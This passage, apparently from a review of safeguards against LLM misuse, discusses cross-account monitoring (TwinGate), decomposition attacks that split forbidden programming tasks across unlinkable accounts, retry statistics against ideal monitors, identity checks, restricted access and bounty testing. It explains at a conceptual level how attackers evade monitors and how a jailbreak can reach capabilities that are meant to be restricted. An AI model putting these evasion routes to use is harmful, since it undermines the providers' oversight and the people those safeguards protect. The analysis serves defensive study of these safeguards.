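In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful tasks split across requests without using account data. They trained a system to group requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when their subjects differ, and used an additional, unchanged model to avoid grouping harmless users who merely share an interest. They report that the system detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false positive rate below 0.2%, and that simulated adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time.

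Later in 2026, the same lead author published a much less favorable test. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 91 programming tasks that models refuse, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality that an attacker would need. They allowed each defense to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, an adapted version of TwinGate stopped no attacks, and the best of the other defenses let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate was running on tasks unlike those its designers had trained it for, which may account for some of the drop. But almost any such monitor can look good in a test that leaves out harmless requests for the same functionality.

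Sun and colleagues also explain why a better monitor wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose three accounts request pieces A, B and C of a forbidden program. They might belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three unrelated programmers. If the requests, timing and account data are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat them identically, however much computation it uses. A monitor that stops the attacker would therefore also block at least one of the programmers.

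Monitoring is less effective when attackers can retry. In the case most favorable to the defender, harmless users return in groups that the provider can recognize, so requests from new accounts stand out. If the attacker made only one attempt, an ideal monitor could then stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. The attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% of the time with sixteen.

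This argument applies to requests that ordinary users also send. A search like BPJ's sends text that hardly anyone else would, so the provider may be able to detect it without knowing who is behind each account. Monitoring is therefore more likely to work against someone looking for a jailbreak than against someone who doesn't need one.

### Identity checks and restricted access

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, or a way to make new accounts harder to create. Their suggestions include reliable identity links, payment, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials. Under a strict rule of one account per verified person, the attacker in the earlier example would need 6,600 identities instead of 6,600 sign-ups.

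These measures depend much less on the wording of a prompt than classifiers do. A prefix that makes a classifier accept a harmful question doesn't help an attacker pass a document check or take over someone's account. To beat an identity check, an attacker has to steal credentials, forge documents, recruit an insider or find a flaw in the sign-up software. McKenzie and colleagues used a sign-up flaw against GPT-5, and this took separate work from the jailbreak. Identity checks are therefore among the layers most likely to fail independently of the rest.

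Restricted access uses the same checks to decide who gets the most dangerous capabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra's full hacking ability or Anthropic's Mythos 5. The separation is incomplete, though, because the public versions run on models with the same skills. Refusals and classifiers keep the public from using those skills, so a strong enough jailbreak could give someone access to them without passing the identity check. Access limits protect regardless of the prompt only if the public model lacks the capability or the provider doesn't offer the capable model to the public.

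These measures mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Identity checks require users to hand over personal documents, which the provider has to protect, and they exclude people who lack the right papers or have good reason to stay anonymous. Vetting tends to favor employees of established firms over students and independent researchers. Monitoring across accounts requires the provider to store and compare the conversations of people nobody suspects. Checks can also fall short of what a government demands, as with the nationality rule that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5.

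### Testing under real bans

The best-documented expert attacks on commercial safeguards did not test account monitoring, because the companies had agreed not to ban the testers. The results therefore can't show how far the same people would have got with ordinary accounts.

Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems as one aim of its ongoing bounty. Participants apply in advance, register with an email address supplied through HackerOne and attack a free version of the model set aside for them. The public rules don't mention bans. Anthropic may measure how quickly its monitors notice these participants, but participants don't have to pay for queries or hide who they are, and they can't publish what they learn.

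There still seem to be no public tests in which attackers face the same monitoring and bans as ordinary users. In such a test, attackers would start with normal accounts and have a fixed budget for replacing any they lost. The provider's monitoring staff wouldn't know which accounts were part of the test. The results would include how many flags each attack raised, how many accounts it used, the time before each ban, and how many harmful answers the attacker had collected by then. They would also need to show how many harmless users the provider banned over the same period, since a provider could stop nearly every attacker by banning accounts at the first flag.
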